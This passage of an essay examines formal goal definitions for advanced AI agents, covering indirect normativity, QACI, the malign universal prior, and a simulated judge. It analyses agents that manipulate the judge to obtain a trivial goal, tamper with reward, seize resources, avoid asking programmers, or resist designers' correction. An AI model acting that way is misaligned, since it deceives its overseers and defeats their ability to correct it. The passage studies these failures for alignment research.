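Even an agent that maximised U perfectly would do harm if the person returned high numbers for the wrong things. Commenters on LessWrong worried that someone shut away for a century to answer a moral question might become ill or resentful and answer out of spite. Christiano replied that she would have unlimited resources to make her life pleasant. But she could also use them badly, by entertaining herself forever or by changing her own character while designing her surroundings. To get help, she would also have to create other minds and organise them into a society without letting its values drift, which one critic thought far too hard for one person.

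Her situation might change her values directly. Christiano expected her to realise quickly that she was in a hypothetical situation, and said that this discovery might change his own views on how much hypothetical people matter morally. If her values are partly selfish, she might conclude that the agent should serve the simulated people instead of us. She might also refuse to simulate Earth, because a faithful simulation would include all its suffering.

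*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) argues that the proposal hides moral choices inside technical choices about the model. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, so a designer might leave it out, but the capacity to feel hungry may help people sympathise with others who suffer. The designer must also decide how long the simulation should run, and people have much weaker intuitions about that than about right and wrong. The argument seems right, although it doesn't show that the result would be bad, since different models might reach similar conclusions after enough thought.

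Picking out H by simplicity adds a further risk. Christiano (2011) warned in *Hazards for formal specifications* that the best specification of a person's behaviour may amount to a description of her whole universe.

All these faults are in the goal. If a wiser person or a better model returned the number, the same agent with the same decision theory would behave better.

### Acting on a number that nobody can compute

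No physical computer could run U() to the end, but an agent can learn something about U's value without computing it exactly. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but would take far too long to count. We can still prove that at most half the numbers below that limit are prime, because 2 is the only even prime. Similarly, to choose between two actions, the agent needs only good evidence about which would make U higher.

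Christiano argued that the agent could have well-founded beliefs about U without understanding its exact form. We can predict that a reflective person would return a low number if she saw the agent torturing people. If the agent can reason as well as we can, it can predict this too, and it will avoid torture. It might also learn about the definition by watching people or asking them. *Superintelligence 21* compares an agent that is learning what to value to someone who wants to help a friend but doesn't know what she needs. He acts on his best guess while trying to learn more about her.

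One commenter used a cryptographic hash to challenge this argument. A hash is a short string that is easy to calculate from a file, but from which nobody can feasibly recover the file. Suppose the designers replace the brain data in the definition with its hash. The definition now begins with an exhaustive search for data that match the hash, then continues as before. U has the same value, and we can still say that it is probably low if the agent tortures people, because we know where the hash came from. The agent cannot reach this conclusion from the formal definition alone unless it can break the hash. We therefore cannot safely assume that an agent can do all the reasoning about U that we can.

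Christiano's write-up had already suggested that an agent unable to predict people could use people's models of one another, or ask them. The critic answered that the agent would first need a usable model of a human, and doubted that it would have enough computing power to build one even from the unhashed scans. The critic also found it unclear what the agent could ask, since we don't know how to define "torture" formally, but admitted having no strong argument that the original version would fail.

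The hash shows that designers can't judge a definition by its value alone, because the agent must also be able to connect the definition with what it knows. But if the original scan file still exists, the agent can hash it, see that the hashes match, and recover the data without a search. It is harder for the agent to treat what people say and do as evidence about the result of a mathematical definition. Christiano called this part of the plan sketchy, because the agent would have to draw mathematical conclusions by assuming that its surroundings are a sample from the universal prior. He expected a properly formulated UDT to manage this, but thought the question needed work.

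Another objection is that the agent might use up the world's resources trying to work out U. Suppose it must choose between two plans and knows that U is 1 under one and 0 under the other, but not which is which. Guessing has an expected utility of 0.5. If the agent first turned a continent into computers, it could find the answer and get 1, unless U is 0 whenever it destroys a continent. If the agent gives this exception a probability of 10%, building the computers has an expected utility of 0.9, so it builds them. It will choose not to build them only if it thinks the exception is more likely than not.

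A defender replied that if an agent could see that taking over our world would raise U, it could probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything valuable. But computing power helps with almost any difficult mathematical goal, so the agent could discover its usefulness before learning anything about people. The defender worried more that an agent with realistic computing power would achieve nothing at all. Another commenter feared that the destructive phase might never end, because the definition of U is so hard to understand.

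Other designs with complicated goals run a similar risk. One is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which would define the goal by what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. The commenter who raised the problem hoped that designers of other systems would understand human values well enough to give the agent some guidance from the start. In Christiano's construction, that guidance comes only from a calculation the agent has not yet understood.

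The excess computation again comes from a fault in the goal. If the same agent had to maximise its total payoff in Newcomb's problem, it could derive the payoff of each choice in a few lines and would not need a continent of computers.

### Why Christiano changed the definition

Christiano later wrote a different version for his work on eliciting latent knowledge, which asks how to get an AI system to report what it knows. When a reader asked what had been wrong with the 2012 version, he said it was unclear whether an AI capable of gaining power could reason about such an abstract definition of utility. He had come to share the basic worry behind the hash objection. A lesser concern was that the simulated people would be very unlike real people and might reach bad conclusions.

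The new version defines utility through questions that a capable AI should find easier. Some require simple predictions about people, and others require predictions about the future that any power-seeking system would need to make. The people who answer live in the real world under the protection of their AI, and each says what should happen next or delegates to someone slightly later in time. Ideally, they could not tell whether their world was the real one or only a possibility the AI was considering. The new version also suits methods for eliciting what an AI knows, because those methods probably can't extract mathematical facts far beyond human understanding.

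The reader pointed out that a long chain of delegation might end with someone in a very unlikely future. An AI can gain power by predicting likely futures, so it might be bad at predicting that person's views. Christiano hoped to keep everyone in the chain similar to the people who would really exist. He also described a problem he could not solve. If people discover that their AI made an early mistake, reporting it might lead the AI to choose a different future in which they would never exist, so they may prefer to say that all is well. The new definition is easier for the agent to reason about, but it still depends on people giving good answers.

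### Making a chosen string more probable

Dai's agent cares about how certain programs run, but we don't know which program describes our physics. Even if we did, we might be unable to find people or paperclips in a record of its run. *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* (Slepnev, 2011) instead proposes that the designer choose a string of bits and have the agent make that string more probable under the universal prior. Slepnev credits Christiano and Gary Drescher for some of the ideas.

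In simplified form, the prior gives a string *x* the probability

P(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

adding over every program *p* that outputs *x*. Some of these programs simulate a world and then read off data from one place in it. Since our world contains the agent, the agent's choice affects what those programs output.

Suppose a program needs 1,000 bits to describe our world and another 50 to specify where to look in it. Each such program that finds *x* adds 2^(−1050) to P(x). If the agent puts *x* in about a million more places, each also taking 50 bits to specify, it adds roughly 2^20 × 2^(−1050) = 2^(−1030). The agent therefore has a reason to rearrange the physical world, even though P(x) is a constant with a fixed definition.

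Slepnev's own example shows how dangerous this is. If the string describes the shape of a paperclip, an agent that can act through the internet will try to make our world look like a paperclip from as many points of view as possible. He compared it with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a reward-maximising agent, and thought both would be willing to kill everyone. He thought his agent would probably not destroy its own processor for the silicon, however, because it would recognise itself as part of the world.

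The method also allows goals that don't score each world separately. An agent could minimise |P(A) − P(B)|, where A describes a paperclip and B a staple. Whether making another paperclip in one world helps would then depend on how many staples exist in other worlds.

A commenter objected that the physical state of a computer's memory looks nothing like the data it stores, and that the instructions for reading the data from memory might be longer than the description of the universe and the data together. If so, the prior would give little weight to the places the designer had in mind, and the agent might get more utility by producing the string in a stranger form.

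Slepnev worried that well-meaning people would choose a string describing a happy brain. He thought this might be better than an unfriendly AI but would still lose much of what people value. The decision theory works as intended in each case, and the harm comes from the choice of string.

### QACI

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, also relies on a person's judgement but does not require a model of their brain. A user receives a large file of random data, called the question, thinks for a day, and sends back a file called the answer. The agent does nothing until the user sends the answer. Its goal depends on what the user *would* have answered if the question file had contained something else.

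One such imagined question might ask for a formal statement of human values. The scheme passes the user's answer to another imagined run of the same day, in which she tries to improve it. This repeats until an answer begins with an agreed phrase that marks the work as finished. An answer file may contain software for later runs, so the user can build up tools and knowledge even though each run lasts only a day.

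The definition therefore has to locate two files instead of describing a mind. Orthogonal, the research organisation that Leake co-founded, argued that files with a causal link to a human are an easier target than a physical quantity such as the amount of diamond in the universe. It accepted that this gives the user power, because the scheme was meant to carry out her values.

*formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* (Leake and Persson, 2023) sets out the mathematics of QACI. The definition covers every universe that a quantum version of a Turing machine could produce. In each one, a function searches for pairs of programs, one that extracts the question file from the state of the world and one that replaces it with a different file of the same length. Simpler and faster pairs get more weight. The definition then runs the altered world forward, locates the answer, and interprets it as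 mathematics that gives each possible action a score between 0 and 1.

The simpler of two suggested ways to combine the scores is a weighted average:

Score(a) = Σ w(h) × u_h(a),

where *h* is a hypothesis about the universe and the positions of the files, *w(h)* is its weight, and *u_h* is the scoring function found under that hypothesis. Suppose two hypotheses have weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If an action scores 0.9 under the first and 0.2 under the second, its total is 0.69. An action with scores of 0.4 and 0.8 gets 0.52, so the agent prefers the other one. An answer from the wrong place can change the decision if its weight is large enough.

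Unlike Christiano's U, this score takes the action as an input. Nesov had advised against that, but it lets the agent compare scores directly instead of having to discover how its choice affects a constant. The user's answer must then include an account of what each action leads to, including any acausal influence, so QACI moves part of the decision theory into the goal.

When Orthogonal announced its founding in April 2023, it named QACI as its main research agenda and hoped for significant progress within months to years. *The QACI alignment plan* indexes posts about the work. In March 2026, Leake's Alignment Forum profile still described her as Orthogonal's head of research, but that isn't evidence of how far QACI has advanced. The 2023 mathematics only partly specifies some components, and it assumes an AI that can make good guesses about the score.

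### When axioms conflict or leave the number open

A program without inputs either returns a value or does not. Axioms can fail in other ways. Suppose a designer follows Nesov in using A for the agent's action and U for its utility, and writes:

- If A = 1, then U = 10.
- If A = 2, then U = 15.
- U is at most 12.

The designer may have added the last line to keep utilities on a convenient scale and forgotten about it. Assuming that A = 2 leads to a contradiction, because U would have to be both 15 and at most 12. The agent can use that contradiction to prove that if A = 2, then U is a trillion. The highest utility it finds for action 1 is 10, so it returns 2.

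If the agent had returned 1, no contradiction would have arisen. An agent looking for the highest provable utility can't distinguish an excellent result from an impossible one, so a mistake about a single action can lead it to choose that action.

The axioms may also contradict each other regardless of what the agent does, for example by stating both that U = 10 and that U = 20. Then the agent can prove any claim about utility. From U = 10, it can prove that either U = 10 or action 1 yields a utility of a trillion. But U = 20 implies that U is not 10, so the agent can conclude that action 1 yields a trillion. The same argument works for action 2 and for any other amount, so the agent's choice depends only on which proofs its search happens to find.

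QACI has a partial safeguard. Its definition interprets the user's answer with a function that turns the text "1+2" into 3 but returns nothing for "hello", so an answer that isn't valid mathematics is discarded. This does not protect against a mistake in the mathematics of the scheme itself. Given Gödel's theorem, designers also can't rely on using the axioms to prove that those same axioms are consistent.

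Axioms can instead be too weak to determine the utility. Suppose that action 2 gives a utility of 0.5, and action 1 gives 1 if the continuum hypothesis is true and 0 otherwise. The continuum hypothesis is a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, neither prove nor refute. A proof-searching agent can find a theorem of the right form only for action 2, so it returns 2. An agent that used probabilities might assign the hypothesis a probability of 60% and return 1. Mathematicians disagree about whether any fact would make that choice right or wrong.

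A simpler omission has the same effect. If the designer forgets to give a utility for action 3, the agent will find no theorem about that action and will not take it, however good it might be. Christiano's U, by contrast, has a definite value as long as the calculation ends, even if the agent can prove almost nothing about that value.

Changing the axioms without changing the agent corrects all these failures, so they too are faults in the goal. The agent does make them worse by trusting every theorem it finds, but an agent that ignored surprisingly high utilities would also miss some real opportunities.

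### What a fixed definition gains and what it makes permanent

Designers might accept these difficulties because a fixed utility function avoids a familiar danger of reward signals. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* notes that an agent whose only goal is to maximise expected reward may take over the mechanism that delivers it, and contrasts this agent with one whose utility function values states of affairs.

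Suppose an agent can either cure a disease or overwrite the memory cell that stores its score. The cure gives a reward of 0.8 and overwriting the cell gives 1, so a reward-maximiser overwrites the cell. Now suppose the agent has Christiano's goal instead, and the simulated people would return 0.8 if they saw the cure and 0.1 if they saw the tampering. The number in the memory cell does not affect what they would return, so the agent chooses the cure. It also has no reason to replace its stored copy of the definition with one that is easier to satisfy, because it judges that plan by its present goal, and a later version of itself with another goal would probably make U lower.

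*Superintelligence 21* makes a similar distinction for agents that learn their values. A reward-seeking agent wants its owner to say "friendly" as often as possible. An agent that treats the word as a clue to something else gains nothing by tricking its owner into saying it, because the trick makes the clue less reliable. A commenter replied that the owner's word is the machine's only training data, so it might just as easily learn to force people to say it. This is a fair objection to a system that must learn what the word stands for, but a constant utility avoids it by defining what the agent should maximise, provided the designer wrote the right definition.

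That condition is hard to meet. Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, points out that a superintelligent machine will do what it is programmed to do, and that a formal specification may match its designers' intentions poorly. Even a small average error can be disastrous. Suppose a definition scores 999 of 1,000 plans within 0.01 of their true value, with all those scores below 0.9, but gives the last plan a score of 1 when its true value is 0. The average error is at most about 0.011, but an agent that picks the highest score will pick the worthless plan. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* calls this problem Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measures once someone optimises for it. The post adds that even a long period of reflection might settle on a mediocre set of values that no small change would improve.

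Christiano's definition fixes a procedure and lets the people it simulates reach their own conclusions. They can keep thinking, simulate the kinds of people humans may later become, and reward the agent for replacing itself with a better design. A commenter under *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* liked it because it assumes less about the nature of morality than a rival proposal. But the choice of person, the data and the rules for running the simulation remain fixed. An agent that maximises the resulting number has no reason to let designers correct these choices, unless it expects the simulated people to want that. A fixed definition also doesn't prevent others from exploiting the agent. In *An argument against indirect normativity*, Slepnev reported an objection related to blackmail that Christiano had agreed was serious.

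An agent that can act only on proofs can't learn from asking people, because their answers are evidence, not theorems. It would fail in the same way with a different goal, such as the number of lives saved, if it had to estimate that quantity from observation. To use such goals, it needs something like Dai's "mathematical intuition", which would have to revise its estimates based on what the agent observes. Dai did not say how to build it.

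## When the agent or others can influence what the goal says

A simulated person who decides the agent's utility may be in the position of Newcomb's predictor. Christiano's goal is the number such a person submits after long reflection. In the 2012 LessWrong discussion of it, a commenter saw a danger in giving this goal to a TDT-style agent. The agent could earn a high number by doing what the person wants, but it could also act so that she produces a definition of utility that is easy to satisfy. The commenter later considered this a strong argument against indirect normativity, whether the person returns a number, a function or something else.

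The agent can influence what the person submits, even though she exists only in a calculation that nobody runs and receives no signal from the agent. She has an unlimited computer and good reasons to work out what the agent will do before she submits anything. What she submits then depends on the agent's policy, just as the predictor's forecast does. If foreseeing some policy would lead her to submit a lax definition, the agent can get that definition by adopting the policy. For example, it might write an argument so persuasive that she would accept it when she foresaw it.

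### A judge who predicts the agent

Suppose a simulated judge must choose between two definitions of utility. The demanding one counts cured diseases, and the agent can attain at most 0.6 under it. The trivial one gives 1 whatever happens. The agent can spend its time on medicine or on writing an argument for the trivial definition. The judge predicts the agent perfectly, and she picks the trivial definition only if she foresees the argument.

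| | Judge picks the demanding definition | Judge picks the trivial definition |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent works on medicine** | 0.6 | 1 |
| **Agent writes the argument** | 0 | 1 |

An agent that treats the verdict as given assigns the same probability *p* to the demanding definition whatever it does. Medicine is then worth 0.6*p* + (1 − *p*), and the argument is worth 1 − *p*. Medicine is worth more unless *p* is zero, so the agent cures diseases. The judge foresees this and picks the demanding definition, so the agent gets a utility of 0.6.

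A TDT agent treats the judge's verdict as depending on its own output. Medicine leads to the demanding definition and a utility of 0.6, while the argument leads to the trivial definition and a utility of 1, so the agent writes the argument and cures nobody. This can happen even if the judge's forecasts are imperfect. If she is right 90% of the time, medicine is worth 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64 and the argument is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The agent prefers the argument whenever her accuracy exceeds 5/7, or about 71%.

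If we apply the earlier test, keeping the decision theory but having the designer write the demanding definition herself, the agent works on medicine, so the problem is in the goal. Choosing a causal agent wouldn't solve it, because that agent would have no reason to cure anyone if the simulated people returned only a number. A TDT agent cares about our world because of the same logical dependence that lets it corrupt its goal.

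### Keeping the agent out of the calculation

Another participant in the discussion replied that the agent cannot control the program that defines its goal if that program takes no input, returns its result blindly, and never runs the agent. AI safety researchers sometimes propose to "box" an AI so that it can't affect the outside world. Here the designers would do the reverse and keep the outer agent from getting into the program. The people inside the program must avoid running hostile AIs anyway, so on this view the outer agent adds no new problem. The original commenter accepted that point.

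A judge isolated in this way chooses a definition without considering the agent. If she picks the demanding one, she does so whether the agent works on medicine or writes its argument, so the agent compares 0.6 with 0.

But this reply seems to imply that the agent can't raise its utility by doing good either, since nothing in the calculation depends on the agent. The same participant therefore distinguished influence on the *value* of the utility from influence on its *definition*. Suppose the people submit a text that defines utility as the number of lives saved in a certain simulated world, and the description of that world includes the agent's code. They can write the text without knowing what the agent will do, yet the number it defines depends on what the agent does. Slepnev's world() likewise has a fixed text but an output that depends on agent().

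The original commenter asked why it mattered whether the people hand over such a text or evaluate it themselves and return the result. Either way, the definition includes the agent's code, openly or through something like the universal prior. The participant answered that the agent may control what the finished definition evaluates to but must not control the researchers while they prepare it.

He also thought the people should let the agent into the definition once they were powerful enough, because its presence there lets them control it. Christiano wanted to go further and let his simulated people run the agent whenever they liked, use the number they returned to guide its behaviour in detail, and watch it reasoning about them while they decided what to return. The original commenter thought Christiano saw the line between definition and value as a safety rule that the people could drop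 once they understood enough theory.

A judge who could watch the agent's reasoning might return 0 whenever she found it had written an argument to win her over. Medicine would then be worth 0.6 and the argument 0. This works if she can recognise manipulation from the reasoning behind it, before the argument has persuaded her. But the commenter was worried that she would fail to recognise it, and an unlimited computer would also let her foresee the most persuasive arguments any agent could write. Isolation at the start therefore makes sense, but the people would still have to judge for themselves when they were ready, with no one outside to check.

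### Whether it is enough never to run the agent

Newcomb's predictor could predict the agent's choice without running its code. She could prove what the code returns, or reason from the fact that the agent follows TDT. The simulated people could do the same, because their memories come from someone who lived in the world where the designers planned the agent, and who may even have helped to design it. If a simulated person reasons that "an agent like that would write the argument" and changes her definition as a result, the agent has influenced the definition even though no one ran the agent.

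So the rule against running the agent is too weak. The verdict must be the same for every policy the agent might adopt. A designer can't guarantee this by searching the program for the agent's name because, as Nesov showed with agent2(), a calculation can depend on an agent it never mentions.

The people might also run the agent by accident. Christiano expected the first person to find company by simulating worlds like Earth, and a simulation that continued past the agent's launch would contain the agent. *Computation Hazards* describes a subtler case, in which a program tests a computer by trying every possible strategy in a game. If the game's rules can express any computation, as even some simple games' rules can, the search eventually simulates every algorithm. There are too many algorithms for this to be feasible on real hardware, but a calculation with unlimited time could do it.

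Partial blindness still helps. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the judge foresees the agent's choice and gives in to the argument, and a 95% chance that she picks the demanding definition regardless. Medicine is worth 0.6 and writing the argument is worth only 0.05, so the agent works on medicine. But suppose it can also write the argument in its spare time, which lowers the value of its medical work from 0.6 to 0.59. Doing both is worth 0.95 × 0.59 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.6105, so the agent writes the argument too. With a 5% chance of success, any manipulation that lowers the value of the medical work by less than about 0.02 is worth trying. Partial blindness keeps the agent from abandoning its work to influence the judge, but it doesn't prevent attempts that barely interfere with that work, and a capable agent may find many of them.

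### The goal as a trade

The commenter who compared Christiano's arrangement to a trade called such an agent an "Instrumentally Friendly AI". It would care about human values only as a means to getting a high number from the simulated people. In earlier discussions of trade between possible worlds, people had assumed that humanity could get at most a small share of any world an unfriendly AI controlled. The commenter suggested that humanity could get almost all of it if designers chose the AI's decision algorithm and utility function carefully, and that such an AI might then be worth building deliberately.

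The terms are favourable because each side can give the other nearly everything it wants while giving up almost nothing. Christiano's agent cares only about the number the simulated people return, so it loses nothing by giving people the whole of our world, apart from any computers it needs to work out what that number will be. The simulated people lose nothing by returning 1 instead of 0. By contrast, an agent that wants paperclips gives up metal whenever it helps people, so it will demand something in return.

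The trade also explains why isolation has a drawback. If the people choose a number without considering what the agent does, they return the same number whether or not it keeps its side of the trade, so it has no reason to keep it. Similarly, a boxed paperclip-maximiser might promise to share the universe if someone releases it. When it later decides whether to keep the promise, it will consider whether the person would have acted differently if it had been going to break it. If she was only guessing, it gains nothing by keeping its word. The simulated people have unlimited computing power, so they could predict the agent's behaviour instead of guessing, but isolation would forbid this because they would have to submit a definition that already contains the agent and the world it affects.

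On this reading, the easily satisfied definition is a bad deal for the people, who make the whole concession and get nothing in return. Whether they end up accepting it depends on which side adapts its policy to the other's. If a judge commits beforehand to always using the demanding definition, the agent has nothing to gain from its argument. But an agent that commits to doing nothing useful until she relaxes her standards might pressure her to adapt instead. The same difficulty arises in all kinds of threats and bargaining.

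### Influence from other worlds

Others besides the agent might also influence the definition. The simulated brain H is the simplest system that matches data about a real person, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program. In the 2011 post on hazards for formal specifications, Christiano pointed out that someone with far greater resources might be simulating the person. The simulator could work out what she would say and change her surroundings to control the results of any experiment on her without her noticing. He added that a TDT-style agent might notice that others were trying to specify its behaviour and shape its output accordingly. A different measure of complexity or a more specific model of computation might fix one of these problems, but he saw no ready solution for all of them.

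In the 2012 discussion, Christiano raised a related worry about the agent's beliefs. If the agent assumed that its environment came from the universal prior, it might conclude that it was living in a simulation whose creator had perverse motives. He developed the argument in a 2016 blog post, which claimed that the universal prior itself may be "malign". Its main steps are:

1. A very short program can simulate a lawful universe, and if that universe runs for long enough, it may produce intelligent beings who come to control much of it.
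2. Some of these beings may realise that programs like the one running their universe count towards the universal prior, and that agents elsewhere may use the prior to make important decisions.
3. They arrange for part of their universe to reproduce the data that such an agent has observed, so the program that simulates them and reads off that part becomes one of the agent's hypotheses.
4. At a decisive moment they change the data, and with it the agent's predictions.

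Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains that each such program must also specify an output channel, the place where the data is read. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change by simple rules, this might be one cell sampled at regular intervals. To show why a short program might take such a roundabout route, he describes a variant of the Python programming language in which the shortest way to do almost anything is to call a command that runs ordinary Python. The shortest programs therefore all bypass any security feature that only the variant has.

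Suppose, with invented figures, that an honest program needs 1,000 bits to describe our universe and 50 bits to pick out one person's brain among about a quadrillion places. A rival program needs 1,000 bits for another universe and 20 for an output channel there. If only one civilisation in a thousand attempts the scheme, that adds 10 bits. The beings also have to choose whom to imitate, but they can ignore places such as dust clouds and the insides of stars. If only a thousand of the quadrillion places matter to an important decision, the choice adds another 10 bits. The rival program then needs 1,040 bits and the honest program 1,050, so the prior gives the rival about a thousand times as much weight. If the output channel takes 40 bits instead of 20, the prior favours the honest program by the same factor.

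The argument therefore depends on constants that nobody has calculated. Christiano guessed that the manipulators' share would be at least one part in a million or a billion, excluding programs that do nothing interesting. He thought it was probably the largest share wherever someone used the prior for a meaningful decision.

A definition like H is more exposed than an ordinary prediction. A forecaster who relies on a false hypothesis may discover the mistake at the next observation. H only has to match a finite file of brain data. Everything the simulated person does after that, including the number she submits, is extrapolation that is never checked against observations. If the shortest program that matches the file belongs to another civilisation, that civilisation chooses the agent's utility.

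### Objections and replies

One critic on the Alignment Forum argued that the beings inside such a program can't know what it outputs. The universal prior is based on a machine that calculates in one place and writes its output in another, where the output can't affect the calculations. In the critic's example, the machine has 80 instructions, each of which may write a 0, a 1 or nothing, and the inhabitants can't see which. They would need about 127 bits of information to guess all the instructions correctly. Their only evidence is that someone may still be running their simulation, which would suggest that its output has been right so far and that changing anything would be foolish.

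Christiano replied that the inhabitants don't need to identify the real output rule. They can try many possible channels using few resources and succeed under a tiny fraction of the possible rules. He thought the rules that happen to record what one camera on Earth sees were a much smaller fraction. The critic still objected that Christiano kept replacing sensible behaviour with random gambles, each of which needed extra bits to explain. But the critic's advice to leave everything unchanged is less convincing for H, because a civilisation that reproduced the brain data would risk nothing by interfering after the data ended.

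nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, raised a different difficulty. No program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program can't simulate an agent who uses it. They could simulate only an agent who uses some computable approximation. If that approximation included their own universe, their simulation would contain a copy of themselves running a further simulation, and every layer would be slower than the one outside it. By the time they saw which of their actions the agent had read, those actions would be long past. Any approximation good enough for practical use would also favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe to produce a few bits is extremely slow.

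A commenter answered that influencing a procedure takes much less than running it. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how the officials will decide whom to trust, and tailor their advice to that, without building a second government to test the plan. The commenter added that theorists learn a lot from idealised cases and correct for the differences afterwards. nostalgebraist replied that some idealisations get even the broad picture wrong. For example, a theory of air without friction misses the thin layer of slow air around a wing, however small the real friction is. He thought a prior containing agents who reason about that same prior was probably another such case.

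Nostalgebraist's objection about speed is the stronger one when the prior belongs to a working agent, which must use an approximation. It doesn't apply to a definition like H, which refers to the exact prior and allows unlimited time. The objection about slow simulations still applies, but here the outsiders need to know only the brain data and what the definition does with its result. They might work out both by reasoning about civilisations like ours.

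Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, was initially sceptical. He had assumed that if the universal prior gives substantial weight to a simulation hypothesis, then we should too, and no one is attacking anything. He changed his mind partly because we know that whatever computes the prior to predict our universe is itself part of that universe, but the prior gives no extra weight to hypotheses in which the data come from a thinking being. Hypotheses therefore need extra bits to specify this, and a universe full of intelligent simulators lets them do so in few bits.

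Wyeth quotes an argument by Wei Dai for giving the simulators a large share. Suppose an agent's real world and the simulators' world have the same laws of physics and differ only in their starting conditions, and the simulators run a trillion copies of the agent's world. For the real world, the program must specify

laws + starting conditions + where to look,

and for a copy it must specify the same laws, the simulators' starting conditions, and where to find the copy. Dai argues that these lengths are about equal, because the simulators and their machines develop naturally from the starting conditions and need no separate description. The copies would then outweigh the original by about a trillion to one. The simulators could also stop each copy soon after they had interfered and start a new one that matched the agent's latest observations, so the agent could never rule them out for good.

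Wyeth answers that a complete hypothesis must also specify the moment of interference. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so if nobody interferes, the agent should eventually learn that nobody will, though this may take many years. He adds that the simulators' world must be simple, produce intelligent life quickly, have enormous computing power, and contain beings who care about influencing other mathematical worlds. If several such worlds exist, they may have to coordinate with one another. He concludes that the argument that the universal prior is malign has no obvious logical flaw, but that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

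Philosophers have questioned whether the universal prior deserves its reputation as an ideal. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, notes that the prior depends on the choice of universal computer, although versions based on different computers converge as data accumulate. This convergence helps little when a goal's definition uses one fixed file of data. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, presents the approach as an attempt to satisfy two reasonable requirements about computability and argues that the attempt fails. If this is right, we have less reason to accept the prior's implication that we are probably in someone's simulation, and the prior is a poor foundation for a goal that no one can later revise.

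Giving up the universal prior might not remove the problem. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that the problem doesn't depend on that prior. Another forum contributor reached a similar view by considering a realistic AI, which has to model surroundings far more complex than itself. On this view, an AI with good reason to think that an alien superintelligence would want to simulate it should take seriously the possibility that it is in such a simulation, whatever prior it started from. LessWrong's index page *Malign Prior Arguments*, last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts on the subject, the latest of which is Wyeth's.

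### Making an agent ignore a path of influence

Designers could try to build an agent that ignores ways it might change its own goal. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) studies this for an agent that learns its values. In the paper's example, the agent gives equal probability to two theories, one on which baking cakes is good and one on which causing deaths is good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may first ask its programmers which theory is right. Suppose it already knows that they will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay undecided and cause three deaths, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It therefore avoids asking and causes the deaths.

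Armstrong's remedy is that no action should change how probable the agent expects each set of values to be:

E[P(u is correct, given action a)] = P(u is correct).

An agent that foresees the answer "cake" would then already have to value only cakes, so it would gain nothing by not asking. But the rule fails for statements that mix facts with values. Suppose either cakes or deaths are easy to make and the other is hard. The agent can make three of the easy thing or one of the hard thing, and will find out which is which before it acts. While it is undecided about values, its expected utility from making the easy thing is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it learned that the hard thing was the good one, it would expect only 1, so it avoids learning this, even though cakes and deaths remain equally likely to be right. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact the agent might learn.

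With this rule, an agent facing the simulated judge could not count on its argument to make the trivial definition more probable. But Armstrong relies on an intuitive understanding of what would happen if the agent took a given action, and he sets aside the theory of such counterfactuals. That theory is the difficult part for a TDT-style agent, because the agent's influence on the judge depends on these counterfactuals. The agent would have to find every calculation that depends on its output and decide which belong to the definition.

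Armstrong's other proposal is an agent that is *indifferent* to changes in its values. It fully pursues one utility function before the change and another afterwards, and gains nothing by causing or preventing the change. In the judge's case, we could subtract 0.4, the difference between the best scores under the two definitions, from the agent's score whenever the judge picks the trivial definition. Medicine and the argument then both score 0.6. The agent no longer has a reason to write the argument, but it has no reason to avoid it either, so a tiny side benefit could still lead the agent to write it. The designer must also know both best scores, or have the agent estimate them, and must specify which changes of values are legitimate.

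A designer using FDT's diagram could instead cut the arrow from the agent's decision to the judge's forecast and give the verdict a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.5 for each definition, medicine is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8 and the argument is worth 0.5, so the agent works on medicine. This works only if the goal separates the definition from its value. When the people return only a number, the agent influences both through the same arrow, so cutting it leaves the agent indifferent to everything. An agent that searches for proofs has no arrow to cut, and it would use any valid proof that went through the judge's forecast.

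An outsider can also influence the goal by simulating the agent while it is still learning what people value, and showing it creatures that look human but want something else. Under UDT, an agent that may have many simulated copies can still act as if it were in the real world, because its choices matter more there, but this helps only if it already knows its utility function. One participant in a forum discussion suggested that the agent disregard the possibility of being in a simulation while it learns. Another answered that nobody knows how to specify formally which hypotheses to exclude, and the first agreed that this was the difficulty.

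A commenter under Wyeth's post proposed that the agent refuse to do what simulators want, so that they would have no reason to simulate it. Others replied that the agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can adopt such a policy, and that those beliefs come from the prior the simulators are trying to influence. Even if the policy protected the agent's beliefs, it could not protect a goal that contains the prior. The search for H is mathematical, so incentives don't affect it, and an agent that maximises U will do so no matter who determined U.

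Limits on program length and running time would exclude many simulated universes. The same discussion considered a predictor that weighs only programs within such limits. Its total error is provably no greater than that of any program it includes, plus a fixed amount that depends on that program's complexity. But this bound still allows one disastrous mistake at a moment that matters. A strict time limit would also exclude a full simulation of our own universe, so the predictor would have to rely on shortcuts, one of which might be a program with goals of its own.

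Someone in the 2012 discussion suggested letting the simulated people choose the right prior. Another participant agreed that the simulated people should be able to correct the agent's first principles, if those principles were good enough to begin with. In Christiano's construction, though, a search for the simplest program has to pick out the first person before she can correct anything.

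## How reasoning about one's own choice goes wrong

A better goal would cure most of the faults in Christiano's construction. But an agent that reasons about its own choice can also go wrong when it wants nothing more complicated than money. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much as it can get. The world program pays out whatever the agent takes:

```
world():
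    return 5 if agent() is 5, otherwise 10
```

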